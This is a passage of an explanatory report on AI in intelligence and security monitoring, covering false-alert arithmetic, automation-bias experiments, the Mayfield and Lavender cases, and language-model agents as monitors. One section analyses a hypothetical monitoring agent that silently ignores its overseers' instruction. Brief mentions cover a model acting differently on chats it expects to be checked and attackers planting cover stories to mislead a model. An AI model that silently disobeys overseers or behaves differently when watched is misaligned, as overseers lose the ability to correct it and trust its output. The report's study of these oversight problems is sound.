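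Some simplification is unavoidable, since ministers have little time. One interviewee thought that a report had failed if it demanded any skill from the reader. But accuracy is a risky measure to keep in a simplified report, because it can be very high even when most alerts are false. The proposal would work only if the analyst considered precision before choosing the final wording. The study makes analysts responsible for assessing error rates, but they may receive one model's output after another has processed it, which makes the errors harder to trace.

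Most participants thought that a finished report usually needed to mention only that AI had played a part. A minister who reads a whole page about a clever tool may give its results too much weight. An early warning can also continue to influence decision-makers after human analysts have judged the risk to be lower. Hughes and colleagues give the example of an AI-based report that predicts an imminent attack.

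The study is not an argument against using AI. It warns that analysts who refuse to use it may miss important patterns and so break the British rule that assessments should be comprehensive. Its main recommendations were:

- standard wording for the limits of AI-based intelligence, and guidance on when to mention AI at all
- reports that any reader can understand, with technical detail available on request
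- training for analysts, decision-makers and their staff
- short, optional expert briefings just before important decisions that depend on AI
- a formal accreditation programme for AI systems used in analysis

In the UK government's *AI will be key to future national security decision making* (2024), Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden promised to consider the findings carefully.

The recommendations would do little for someone in el-Masri's position. The study covered strategic decisions by ministers and senior officials, but excluded operational decisions, intelligence from allies, and the use of AI to justify investigations or warrants. An error about one person is more likely to pass through those channels than to reach a minister.

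PFIAB had suggested a different remedy in 1990. In 1984, American analysts had confidently dismissed Soviet fears of an attack, and the board thought they should have resisted the pressure to reach a single conclusion. In the most serious cases, it wanted reports to give a few rival explanations, each with a rough probability and an estimate of the harm if the reader wrongly rejected it. A report on the dispatcher might give a 90% chance that the calls were innocent and a 10% chance that they came from an accomplice. The board also wanted reports to list future signs that could change the assessment. For the dispatcher, the most useful sign would be someone answering the number with the name of a taxi company.

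## Does human review catch the errors?

People who review alerts approve some false ones and reject some correct ones. Human review therefore works like a second test with its own error rates, and the same arithmetic applies to it.

### Review as a second test

Recall the invented example in which software looks for 1,000 couriers among Pakistan's phone users and raises 500 correct alerts and 4,400 false ones. Suppose that a reviewer accepts 90% of the correct alerts. What happens next depends on how many of the false ones the reviewer also accepts:

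| Share of false alerts accepted | Couriers passed on | Harmless people passed on | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 450 | 2,200 | 17% |
| 10% | 450 | 440 | 51% |
| 1% | 450 | 44 | 91% |

Without review, precision would be 10%. Even with a good reviewer, who catches nine in ten false alerts, about half of the people the agency then acts against are harmless. The reviewer also wrongly clears 50 couriers, in addition to the 500 the software missed.

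Accepting only 10% of the false alerts is hard because the software has already dismissed the people who are easy to tell from couriers, such as a typical shopkeeper. The 4,400 harmless people it flagged are the one in 12,500 whose phone records look most like a courier's. A reviewer who sees only those records may be no better than the software at telling a lorry driver from a courier. Such a reviewer might accept 60% of both groups, passing on 300 couriers and 2,640 harmless people. Precision would still be 10%, and the agency would have missed 200 couriers that the software had flagged.

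Review therefore improves precision only if the reviewer knows something that the software did not use. This could be a new fact, such as the name of the haulage firm that pays the phone bill, or background knowledge. For example, an analyst who grew up in Peshawar may recognise a bus route in movements that the software scored as suspicious.

### How many alerts should people review?

An agency that gets more alerts than its analysts can review has to decide what to do with the rest. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) simulates this problem for a team that protects computer networks. In the simulation, three detectors together flag 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events. Analysts review as many alerts as they have time for, accepting 90% of the correct alerts they review and 5% of the false ones. The system acts on every alert that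 nobody reviews.

When analysts reviewed 12% of the alerts, the probability that the system acted on a harmless event was 0.126, and the probability that it acted on an attack was 0.971. With full review, these fell to 0.007 and 0.885. Since 2% of events in the model are attacks, 10,000 events would turn out like this:

| Share of alerts reviewed | Attacks acted on (of 200) | Harmless events acted on (of 9,800) | Precision |
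|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 12% | 194 | 1,235 | 14% |
| 25% | 192 | 1,068 | 15% |
| 100% | 177 | 69 | 72% |

Full review prevents more than 1,100 false alarms from being acted on, but 17 more attacks get through because the analysts wrongly reject a tenth of the correct alerts.

Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that an intermediate amount of review is best, but their equations don't support this. In the model, each additional review has the same average effect as the last, so if one review is worthwhile, they all are. With these numbers, and ignoring the analysts' wages, full review is better than none unless a missed attack is more than about 68 times as bad as acting on a false alarm. Partial review makes more sense when some alerts are more doubtful than others, because analysts can concentrate on those, but in the model they choose alerts at random.

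The result also depends on what the system does with unreviewed alerts. If it acted only on alerts a person had approved, reviewing 12% of alerts would stop only about 21 of the 200 attacks, and more review would always improve detection.

The simulation uses illustrative figures, not data from a real security team, and assumes that analysts stay equally accurate no matter how many alerts they read. Psychologists and political scientists have tried to measure how accurate reviewers are.

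### Experiments on automation bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each of ten partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing, and whether the advice was right.

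People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject. But the figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they don't measure how often the advice misled people.

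Many participants also had good reason to listen to an adviser that had supposedly passed extensive tests, because they could barely tell the aircraft apart. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and guessing would have produced 2.5. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

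Some people used the advice well. Among those who had done badly during practice, the share of changed answers that were improvements rose with their background in AI, from about 50% to nearly 70%.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*) ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could work out the answer from the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the earlier participants.

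Those percentages understate how often both groups followed the AI when it was wrong, because the total includes trials in which it was right. The rate was about 8% for the cadets and about 18% for the public, according to a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the difference, but they didn't test this. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of practice answers right compared with 52% for the public, and they took part three years later, when AI was more familiar. But the cadets responded sensibly to information about the adviser, changing their answers 8.5% of the time when it had been extensively tested and 4.6% when it was still being tested. The young people from the general public made almost no distinction.

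By the researchers' count, both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this probably exaggerates their distrust. The number of trials is about what one would expect if it included every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the participant had already given the correct answer and had nothing to change.

Still, rejecting a system's correct advice can be as deadly as accepting its mistakes. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode the system under extreme stress.

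Neither experiment used working intelligence analysts. Studies of other experts give some reason for optimism. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work. Among the nine, the studies that did the same found much weaker evidence of bias. Many of the rest used workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, who had no stake in the answers and tried to finish as many tasks as they could. An expert analyst with a quota of alerts to clear by a deadline may have a similar incentive.

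The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct its mistakes if a correction took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI.

### When nearly every alert is false

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that can set in when people handle a long run of alerts, most of them false. A tired analyst will dismiss more real threats if closing an alert is easier than approving it, and will approve more false alerts, harming people who pose no threat, if approving is easier.

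The first kind of fatigue can look like an improvement to a manager who tracks only precision. Suppose the reviewer in the courier example starts accepting only 60% of correct alerts and 5% of false ones. The reviewer now forwards alerts about 300 couriers and 220 harmless people, which raises precision from 51% to 58%, but rejects alerts about 200 couriers instead of 50.

The share of correct decisions is a poor measure of whether human review catches errors, because an analyst who rejects every alert unread is nearly always right when real threats are rare. Analysts may also get too little practice with real threats to recognise them easily.

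Making the software more reliable can weaken human review. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the software was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. If 99 alerts out of 100 are correct, a reviewer who approves them unread will nearly always be right, and has little reason to expect the one that is wrong. The software and reviewer together may still make fewer mistakes than before, but an agency can't assume that the reviewer will catch the same share of the software's errors.

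### Brandon Mayfield

In March 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid and killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent a digital image of it to the FBI. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, describes what happened next.

FBI software compared the fingerprint from the Madrid bombings with millions on file and returned 20 candidates. An examiner studied them side by side with the print and decided that it came from Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner and then a unit chief agreed. The FBI watched Mayfield around the clock and secretly searched his home and office, but found nothing that specifically linked him to the bombings. On 6 May agents arrested him as a material witness, meaning someone whose testimony a court may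 need.

The court appointed its own fingerprint expert, who agreed with the FBI on 19 May. That same day, the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. The court let Mayfield go home the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification and apologised.

The software had worked as intended. Daoud's print wasn't in the database, so the software could only return someone else's, and one of the millions of prints there was very similar. FBI examiners later used ten of the same features to match the print to Daoud.

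Automation bias alone doesn't seem to explain this error. Some members of an international panel that reviewed it blamed too much faith in the technology. The Office of the Inspector General disagreed, noting that the first examiner had searched for matches to at least seven other prints from Madrid and declined to identify anyone from the results.

The examiners went wrong in the comparison itself. After finding the ten similarities, they began to reason backwards, taking details from Mayfield's clear print and "finding" them in the murky Madrid print, where they did not exist. They also explained away the differences. Under FBI rules, a single difference rules out a match unless the examiner has a valid explanation for it. The whole upper left part of the Madrid print looked unlike Mayfield's, so the examiners decided that it came from a separate touch, possibly by another person. The inspector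 general found the evidence for this contradictory at best. The examiners' explanations for several other differences were each plausible, but they relied on too many of them.

The second examiner knew what the first had concluded. The inspector general found no compelling evidence that this caused the error, because the court's expert, who had no colleague to contradict, made the same mistake. But the court had asked that expert to review the FBI's identification, so the expert also knew about the earlier conclusion. Four people endorsed the match, and all but the first examiner knew that someone else had already made it.

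The Spanish police had already given the FBI a chance to correct the mistake on 13 April, when they reported that the print did not match Mayfield's. Two days later, before finding out why the Spanish police disagreed, the FBI laboratory repeated that it was "absolutely confident". It then sent an examiner to Madrid to explain the match instead of asking someone new to look at the prints.

By this time the examiners had learned that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. They hadn't known either fact when they made the match, and neither was evidence about whose finger had touched the bag. One of them admitted that if the suspect had been more like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from washing-machine advertisements, the laboratory might have been more sceptical. The inspector general concluded that overconfidence and the similarity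 of the prints were the main reasons the laboratory didn't reconsider, but that what it knew about Mayfield probably contributed.

### Lavender

The fingerprint examiners in the Mayfield case spent a long time on their review. The most serious allegations of hurried review concern Lavender, a tool that Israeli military intelligence has used in the war in Gaza.

Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the magazine +972, reported that the Israeli army had used the Lavender system to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. The article drew on six Israeli intelligence officials and reported that Lavender had a known error rate of 10%, according to ANI's *Israel military using AI to bomb targets in Gaza*. Abraham wrote that early in the war officers could adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them (quoted in Longreads, 2024). One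 source called the human reviewers a "rubber stamp" and said they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure it was a man.

Suppose the 10% means that one in ten people on the list was not a militant. A list of 10,000 names would then contain 1,000 errors. If 100 of those were women and all the militants were men, checking that each target was male would remove the women and leave 900 errors, raising precision from 90% to about 91%. Spending an hour on each name instead of twenty seconds would achieve no more if the reviewer still checked only the target's sex.

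The IDF (2024), Israel's armed forces, reject this account. They call it "completely false" that AI autonomously selects targets or that they use such tools to strike in breach of international law. Their statement, last updated in October 2026, describes Lavender as a database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. They say it is not a list of people whom soldiers may attack, and that inclusion can never be the only basis for identifying a target. According to the IDF, a trained analyst must identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike, after a separate assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians. The IDF argue that such tools reduce mistakes by giving analysts easier access to relevant, up-to-date information.

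The Washington Post published its own investigation in December 2024, based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people. It reported that vetting a target suggested by Lavender or by Habsora, a related tool also known as the Gospel, took between three minutes and five hours. Before the war, soldiers needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources or analysts to confirm one of Lavender's predictions, but the requirement fell to one when the war started. A soldier told the newspaper that poorly trained troops had sometimes attacked people with no confirmation, and another person said that at times they only had to confirm that the target was male.

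That last detail matches +972's report, but both publications relied on anonymous sources and may have spoken to some of the same people, so this could be one account reported twice.

Kahn and colleagues, citing the Post, say that early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably incorrect. The range of review times the Post reported is a good reason to doubt that 20 seconds was normal. But it doesn't show that the reviews were adequate, since the same article describes attacks without any confirmation.

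Much of what the IDF and the soldiers say could be true, because the IDF mostly describes its rules and the soldiers describe what people did. A busy unit can ignore a rule that an analyst must examine each case independently. The IDF's statement gives no review times, rejection rates or error rates, which would help show how well the rule worked.

The IDF told the Guardian in 2024 that they used no AI system that tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. But three people told the Post that Lavender scored each person on how likely they were to belong to a militant group, based on signs such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing phone numbers. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that nobody can fully check the reported claims unless the IDF open their systems to outsiders.

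The Post also reported that senior commanders weren't told whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. If so, a commander who wanted to be more careful with the algorithm's recommendations couldn't tell which ones they were.

### Making review more effective

Reviewers can reject many alerts when the job allows it. Staff who check airline passenger data in the European Union rejected more than four in five of the software's matches in 2018 and 2019. Experiments and past failures suggest several ways to make this more likely, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

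Reviewers need enough time to look for evidence that would clear someone. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers after AI advice in the harder rounds, which combined less time with a more obscured picture, so it's unclear how much of the effect came from the time limit. Software can also increase the work far faster than an agency can hire. Aviv Kohavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza in a year and that Habsora produced 100 a day, which would be 730 times as many over a year. Unless the army had vastly more reviewers, each target must have received much less human work than before.

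Giving reviewers more time helps little if they lack the authority to refuse. The Spanish police reached the right answer about Mayfield, but they could not make the FBI accept it. The CIA officers holding Khaled el-Masri in Afghanistan decided within weeks that he wasn't a terrorist, but their headquarters kept him locked up for months.

Reviewers should also be free to say that they can't tell. The inspector general warned that the FBI's criteria for reporting an "inconclusive" result could pressure examiners to declare a match in a difficult case, especially after a terrible crime.

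Another approach is to hide the software's score until the reviewer has made a first judgement. Someone who opens a file marked "97 out of 100" may look for reasons to agree, much as the FBI's examiners found features of Mayfield's fingerprint in the Madrid print. The inspector general recommended that examiners write down what they see in a crime-scene print before they compare it with a suspect's.

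In the aircraft experiments, participants also gave an answer before they saw the advice, and the cadets seldom abandoned a correct answer. But no comparison group saw the advice first, so the results don't establish that the order helped. Hiding the score permanently would waste information, because a score of 97 may well deserve more suspicion than a 71. The reviewer can see the score after recording a judgement and then explain any change of mind.

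A second reviewer helps only if they work independently. In the courier example, the first reviewer forwarded 450 couriers and 440 harmless people. If a second reviewer has the same error rates but makes mistakes unrelated to the first reviewer's, 405 couriers and 44 harmless people remain, and precision rises from 51% to 90%. If the second reviewer always agrees with the first, precision stays at 51%.

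The Mayfield case shows how easily several reviewers can make the same mistake. The inspector general recommended blind verification, in which the second examiner doesn't know the first one's conclusion. This would remove one source of shared error, but an unusually similar print could still mislead two examiners working independently. An agency might catch more errors by giving the second reviewer different evidence.

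To find out how well any of this works, an agency can add test cases with known answers to the review queue. The aircraft experiments measured automation bias in essentially the same way, since the researchers knew which advice was wrong. Suppose an agency mixes 50 realistic false alerts into an analyst's work over a month and the analyst approves five. The estimated rate of false approvals is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 22%. That is imprecise, but enough to distinguish a careful reviewer from one who approves half of the false alerts. The agency should also include some real threats from old cases, or an analyst could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

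The test cases have to be as hard to judge as the real ones. If they are ordinary people picked at random, reviewers will rule them out too easily, and the results will overstate how well review catches real errors. The agency must also remove the test cases before anyone acts on them or adds them to a database.

Finally, reviewers should record their reasons. The FBI examiner who verified the match with Mayfield did not have to document which features led to that conclusion. The examiner had retired by the time of the investigation and declined an interview, so the inspector general had difficulty judging whether knowing the first result had influenced the verification. A written record would also have shown how many of the supposed similarities the examiner noticed independently.

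Reviewers need to have their own reasons for accepting or rejecting an AI system's output. *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), from the British programme LASR, warns that an explanation written by AI can hide the real basis for the output. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, and that having people verify the output independently helps more.

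However, writing reasons takes effort, and the labelling experiment suggests that people correct fewer mistakes when correcting them is more work. If an analyst can approve an alert with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it, the analyst will probably approve too many. The form should require a paragraph for either decision.

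## What changes when an AI agent does the monitoring?

A fixed classifier, such as SKYNET's software, scores every item the same way. An AI agent built on a language model can read a whole conversation, decide what other information it needs and look it up. It can then explain in writing why it raised an alert. Its operators can change what it looks for by rewriting its instructions in plain English, without collecting new training examples.

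Suppose a man under surveillance texts his cousin, "The cake has to be in place before the stadium fills up." A keyword filter doesn't flag the message because "cake" isn't on its list. An agent might look up the cousin, find that she runs a catering firm and move on. Or it might interpret "cake" as a bomb and the catering firm as cover. The ability to interpret euphemisms can help an agent catch plotters who avoid the word "bomb", but it can also lead the agent to find euphemisms in innocent messages.

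An agent's error rates are also harder to determine. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026), a review of 74 studies, describes the older tools as inflexible but predictable. A classifier's false-positive rate changes only when the data change, but an agent's can also change with the wording of its instructions or which searches it runs.

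### An imaginary agent that looks for bomb plots

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) works through a hypothetical case in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to monitor chats. The case is meant to demonstrate a method, and its failures are ones the researchers think could happen, not ones anyone has observed.

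The agency has legal access to the chat groups of people it suspects of wanting to commit terrorism. Its agent can also use the internet, news feeds and other national intelligence. The system works as a loop:

1. The agent reads the chats. If it detects a bomb plot, it sends an alert to an intelligence officer, and it stores the chats it doesn't flag.
2. The officer decides what the agency should do about the alert.
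3. Overseers read samples of both flagged and unflagged chats. They also check whether the agent caught plots that they hear about from other sources.
4. If the overseers are dissatisfied, they can update the agent or its instructions, make it more sensitive to certain terms, or add and exclude terms. They can also require another check of flagged chats before anyone acts, or take the agent out of operation.

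Barrett and colleagues use System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and draw the system as a loop of controls and feedback. They then ask how each control could lead to a loss if people failed to use it, used it needlessly, used it at the wrong time, or kept it up for too long or not long enough, and they look for possible causes.

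The paper analyzes one kind of loss, a bomb exploding in a crowded place. It therefore treats false positives as a problem mostly because they use up officers' time, and it only briefly mentions the people whom the agent wrongly flags. An analysis that started from a police raid on an innocent caterer would cover many of the same failures but might recommend different settings.

### How overseers can cause false positives

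The overseers may set the terms too broadly because they can't decide what good monitoring looks like or have misread how terrorists behave. Their choice of definition can greatly change how many texts a model flags. *Beyond the pale* (Nikolaev and Mattheis, 2026) used four language models to find extremist texts among 200,000 documents, most of them from the web. One model, Qwen 2.5, flagged 373 texts under one researcher's definition of extremism, 519 under the British government's and 680 under another researcher's.

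Adding a keyword might cause over-flagging, or it might change the agent's behaviour in unrelated ways. Another model in the same study, Llama 3.3, flagged 1,356 texts under one definition but only 1,262 when asked whether a text met *any* of the three, though the broader question should have produced at least as many. Overseers who add a term therefore can't assume that the agent will treat all other chats as before, and they would need to rerun it on old chats with known answers.

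Giving the agent examples of suspicious language can also have mixed effects. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the slang of two extremist forums. When sample posts were added to the prompt, most models recognised more of the forums' own words but also mistook more ordinary words for slang. The samples also greatly improved the models' understanding of the slang. On one forum, the share of terms that Llama 3.3 defined correctly rose from 45% without context to 90% with ten posts. Even a correct translation doesn't establish a threat. For example, one post full of the forum's jargon advised readers to exercise.

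Barrett and colleagues also consider overseers who miscalculate the agent's error rates, which is easy to do. Suppose the agent reads 100,000 chats in a month, of which 20 are about bomb plots, and flags 300 chats, including 15 of the 20. The overseers sample 100 flagged chats and find about 95 mistakes. They also sample 1,000 unflagged chats and probably find none. If they combine the samples, they get 95 errors in 1,100 chats, or about 9%, which is neither the false-positive rate (0.3%) nor the share of alerts that are wrong (95%).

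The second sample is also far too small. It has only about a 5% chance of including any of the five chats about plots that the agent missed, and finding none would be consistent with as many as 300 missed chats. Overseers who see 95 false positives and no false negatives may make the agent less sensitive, even though it already misses a quarter of the chats about plots.

The agency might also depend so heavily on the agent that it keeps using the agent's results despite known errors. If the agency has moved its linguists to other work, it may have no other way to read the chats. Officers may then dismiss the alert about the caterer each time it appears, without anyone fixing the instruction that causes it.

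### An agent that ignores an instruction

In another scenario, the overseers tell the agent to flag every chat that contains a certain term. The agent learns that this would produce many false positives and overwhelm the staff, so it doesn't follow the instruction. The overseers may then force it to comply, which could make a successful attack more likely.

The agent could be right to ignore an instruction from its overseers. Suppose it raises 200 alerts a week, ten of them about real plots, and the officers have time to check all 200. The overseers then order it to flag every chat containing the word "cake", which would add 1,800 alerts, one of them about a real plot. The officers could still check only 200 alerts, a tenth of the new total, and if they chose at random, they would find about one of the 11 plots. If the agent ignores the order, they can find ten.

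The overseers don't know this, so when they sample some unflagged chats and see the word "cake", they conclude that the agent is broken. Their correction then causes the flood of alerts that the agent had been preventing.

But the agent could also be wrong. An informant may have told the overseers that one group calls its bomb a "cake". If the agent hasn't seen the informant's report, it may interpret the word as it is used in thousands of messages about birthday parties, and suppress the one alert about a real bomb. The overseers can't tell from the missing alerts alone whether the agent has noticed something they overlooked or lacks a fact they know.

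Even if the agent is right about the workload, it does harm by silently ignoring the instruction. The officers will believe they are seeing every chat that mentions a cake. If no such alerts arrive, they may conclude that the group has dropped its plan. The overseers will also misjudge the effect of their next instruction, because they are wrong about how the agent responds to the first.

A better agent would report that the instruction would add about 1,800 alerts a week and ask whether to go ahead. The overseers could then limit the term to the group the informant mentioned, or send the matches to a separate queue. They could also leave the word search to a simple filter, which cannot choose to ignore it. Before forcing any correction, they should test it on last month's chats and count the alerts.

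Giving reviewers fewer alerts can be worthwhile even if some real threats are lost. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested language models on alerts from a simulated computer network. A model removed about 90% of the false positives it was given, but it also discarded 31–44% of the attacks. At those rates, 1,000 false alerts and 100 real ones would shrink to 100 false and 56 to 69 real. If the staff could read only 110 alerts, they would find about ten attacks without the model and 40 to 45 with it. If they could read all 1,100, they would miss at least 31 attacks by using the model.

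In that experiment, however, the model had permission to close alerts. An agency that gives such permission can measure the losses and decide whether to accept them, but it can't if it doesn't know that the agent is suppressing anything. Sampling may reveal the problem, unless the model behaves differently on the chats it expects people to check.

### How often do language models raise false alerts?

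Intelligence agencies haven't published error rates for their agents, but researchers have tested language models on records and alerts from computer networks. In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection*, Gelman, Hastings and Kenley (2025) had two models screen 385 synthetic log entries, four of which showed signs of an insider threat. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports how well models separated real alerts from false ones in two collections of alerts. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave agents 1,247 alerts and let them choose what to look up.

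| Test | Model | Harmless cases flagged | Real threats flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 385 log entries | GPT-4o | 44% | 4 of 4 |
| 385 log entries | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 10% | 4 of 4 |
| 100 alerts | GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 43 of 50 |
| 100 alerts | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8% | 50 of 50 |
| 35 alerts | GPT-5 | 0% | 4 of 5 |
| 1,247 alerts | GPT-4.1, a few searches and one decision | 0.1% | 134 of 225 |
| 1,247 alerts | GPT-4.1, reviewing its own decision | 6.4% | 110 of 225 |

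Newer models have overtaken all of these, so the table is a poor guide to what the best models can do now. Some of the tests were also very small. GPT-5 wrongly flagged none of 30 harmless alerts, but this is compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 10%, which is high if threats are rare. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found all four threats in the log entries, but only about 9% of its alerts were correct, compared with about 2% for GPT-4o.

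In the tests on alerts, another detector had already flagged the suspicious cases, so the models did the job of a human reviewer. *SIR-Bench* (2026) estimates that experienced security analysts reject 70–80% of false alerts and catch 85–90% of real incidents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than these estimates, but on different alerts.

Models with the same summary score can differ greatly in how many false positives they produce. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested ten models on the records of an imaginary company with three insider threats. Models whose final verdicts were equally accurate differed roughly a hundredfold in how many false alerts they raised when first sorting the records. In one scenario, an attacker tricks an employee over the phone and then logs in to the employee's account. The weaker models detected the attack but blamed the victim, whose name was on the login record.

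Agents can also draw the wrong conclusion from a search that finds nothing. In the study by Tsegai and colleagues, one kind of agent dismissed 99% of attack alerts when all its searches came back empty, compared with 30% when at least one search found something. But an empty search may only mean the agent looked in the wrong place. The same mistake could produce false positives if an agent searched for an innocent explanation, found none and concluded that none existed.

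Letting an agent check its own work increased its errors. When one type of agent reviewed its decisions, it corrected 16 mistakes but made 79 new ones, and its false positives rose from 8 to 65. It made most of its changes without new evidence. Tsegai and colleagues got much better results by having a second agent challenge the first without seeing its private reasoning, and a third decide between them. This system missed 3% of attack alerts, and about 5% of the alerts it passed on were false.

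A fixed rule could have done even better on the same alerts. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 were of two types, both concerning web-server errors, and no harmless alert in the sample was of either type. A rule that flagged only those two types would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false positives. Choosing that rule takes hindsight, and harmless visitors cause web errors too, but the comparison suggests that agencies should test an expensive agent against a simpler method.

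Extremist writing may resemble terrorists' chats more closely than network logs do. Nikolaev and Mattheis had a second language model check the texts that a first had flagged, and Mattheis, an expert on extremism, then read 30 of the texts that both models had accepted. Ten were extremist, six were hate speech, and four were news articles, some of them about terrorism. The first model, Gemma 4, had flagged at most 301 of the 200,000 texts under any one definition, so its false-positive rate was no higher than about 0.15%. Even so, if only extremism counts, roughly two-thirds of the alerts that passed the second check were wrong.

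### Chats that OpenAI reports to the police

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses a system that partly resembles the one Barrett and colleagues imagined. Software flags violent conversations, staff review them, and the company decides whether to tell the police. According to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, the software flagged a user's descriptions of gun violence in June 2025. About a dozen employees examined the chats, and some wanted to alert the Canadian authorities, but the company's leaders decided the case didn't meet their standard of a "credible and imminent risk". In February 2026, the user allegedly killed eight people in British Columbia.

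Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* says OpenAI typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year and worried that police visits could distress young people and their families. After the shooting, OpenAI said it had strengthened its procedures and would now report such a user. In the third quarter of 2026, it made more than 200 referrals, over 25 times the earlier rate.

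*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that OpenAI gave no baseline for judging the number of referrals. The company may have lowered its threshold, or more users may have written about violence. Outsiders also don't know how many of the people it reported were dangerous. In some cases, it may never be clear whether a user was dangerous. OpenAI didn't report a Texas teenager who role-played a school shooting in detail, and as far as its employees know, the teenager hasn't hurt anyone.

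### Invented facts

A classifier can give a harmless person a high score, but a language model can also make up evidence against them, such as a meeting with a bomb-maker. Palmieri and colleagues found that more than 20 of the 74 studies they reviewed named invented facts as a concern, but only one had measured how often they occurred in a complete system for open-source intelligence. The rate was 4%, under favourable conditions that other researchers can't reproduce.

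If that rate applied to each statement separately, an alert with ten supporting statements would have about a one in three chance of containing at least one invention. Officers may also remember the most dramatic statement. In Flynt's tests, loosely structured prompts made models of every quality invent terms, so an agency could reduce some kinds of invention by giving the agent a fixed list of categories.

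The tests in this field have other weaknesses too. Palmieri and colleagues found no shared benchmark for comparing systems, and all the agents in their survey had been tested only in benign conditions, which agencies can't expect when monitoring terrorists and spies. In Canale's simulation, attackers could get the model to dismiss more real attacks by writing cover stories into the records it read. Someone could perhaps use the same trick to frame a rival, causing a false positive.

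The form of a test also matters. Palmieri and colleagues cite one in which GPT-4o answered 91% of multiple-choice cybersecurity questions correctly, compared with 72% for human experts. But when other researchers tested models on an analyst's workflow, including sorting messy material and writing reports, none described complex threats well enough to satisfy analysts. Those results also come from older models, but they are a good reason to distrust exam scores as evidence that an agent can do the job.

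### Why a written reason can make an alert harder to reject

An officer who sees only a score of 74 has to work out for himself what the cake means. An agent might instead write that the suspect is using a food term for an explosive, that he mentions a crowded venue, and that his cousin's firm has access to the stadium. This is more useful than a score if the alert is correct, but if it is false, the officer has to find a better explanation for three suspicious details that the agent has already connected.

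The three facts also look like separate pieces of evidence, but two come from the same text message and the third is suspicious only if the cake is a bomb. The agent may have left out the invoice for the cake.

Experiments suggest that an AI system's explanations persuade people even when its answer is wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people received difficult factual questions along with an AI system's answers. Explanations made them rely more on correct answers, but also on incorrect ones. They relied less on incorrect answers when the system provided links to sources, or when the explanation contradicted itself.

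In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tried a different remedy. They showed people science and maths problems too hard for most of them to solve, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong.

| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% |
| Answer and arguments for it | 74% | 58% |
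| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

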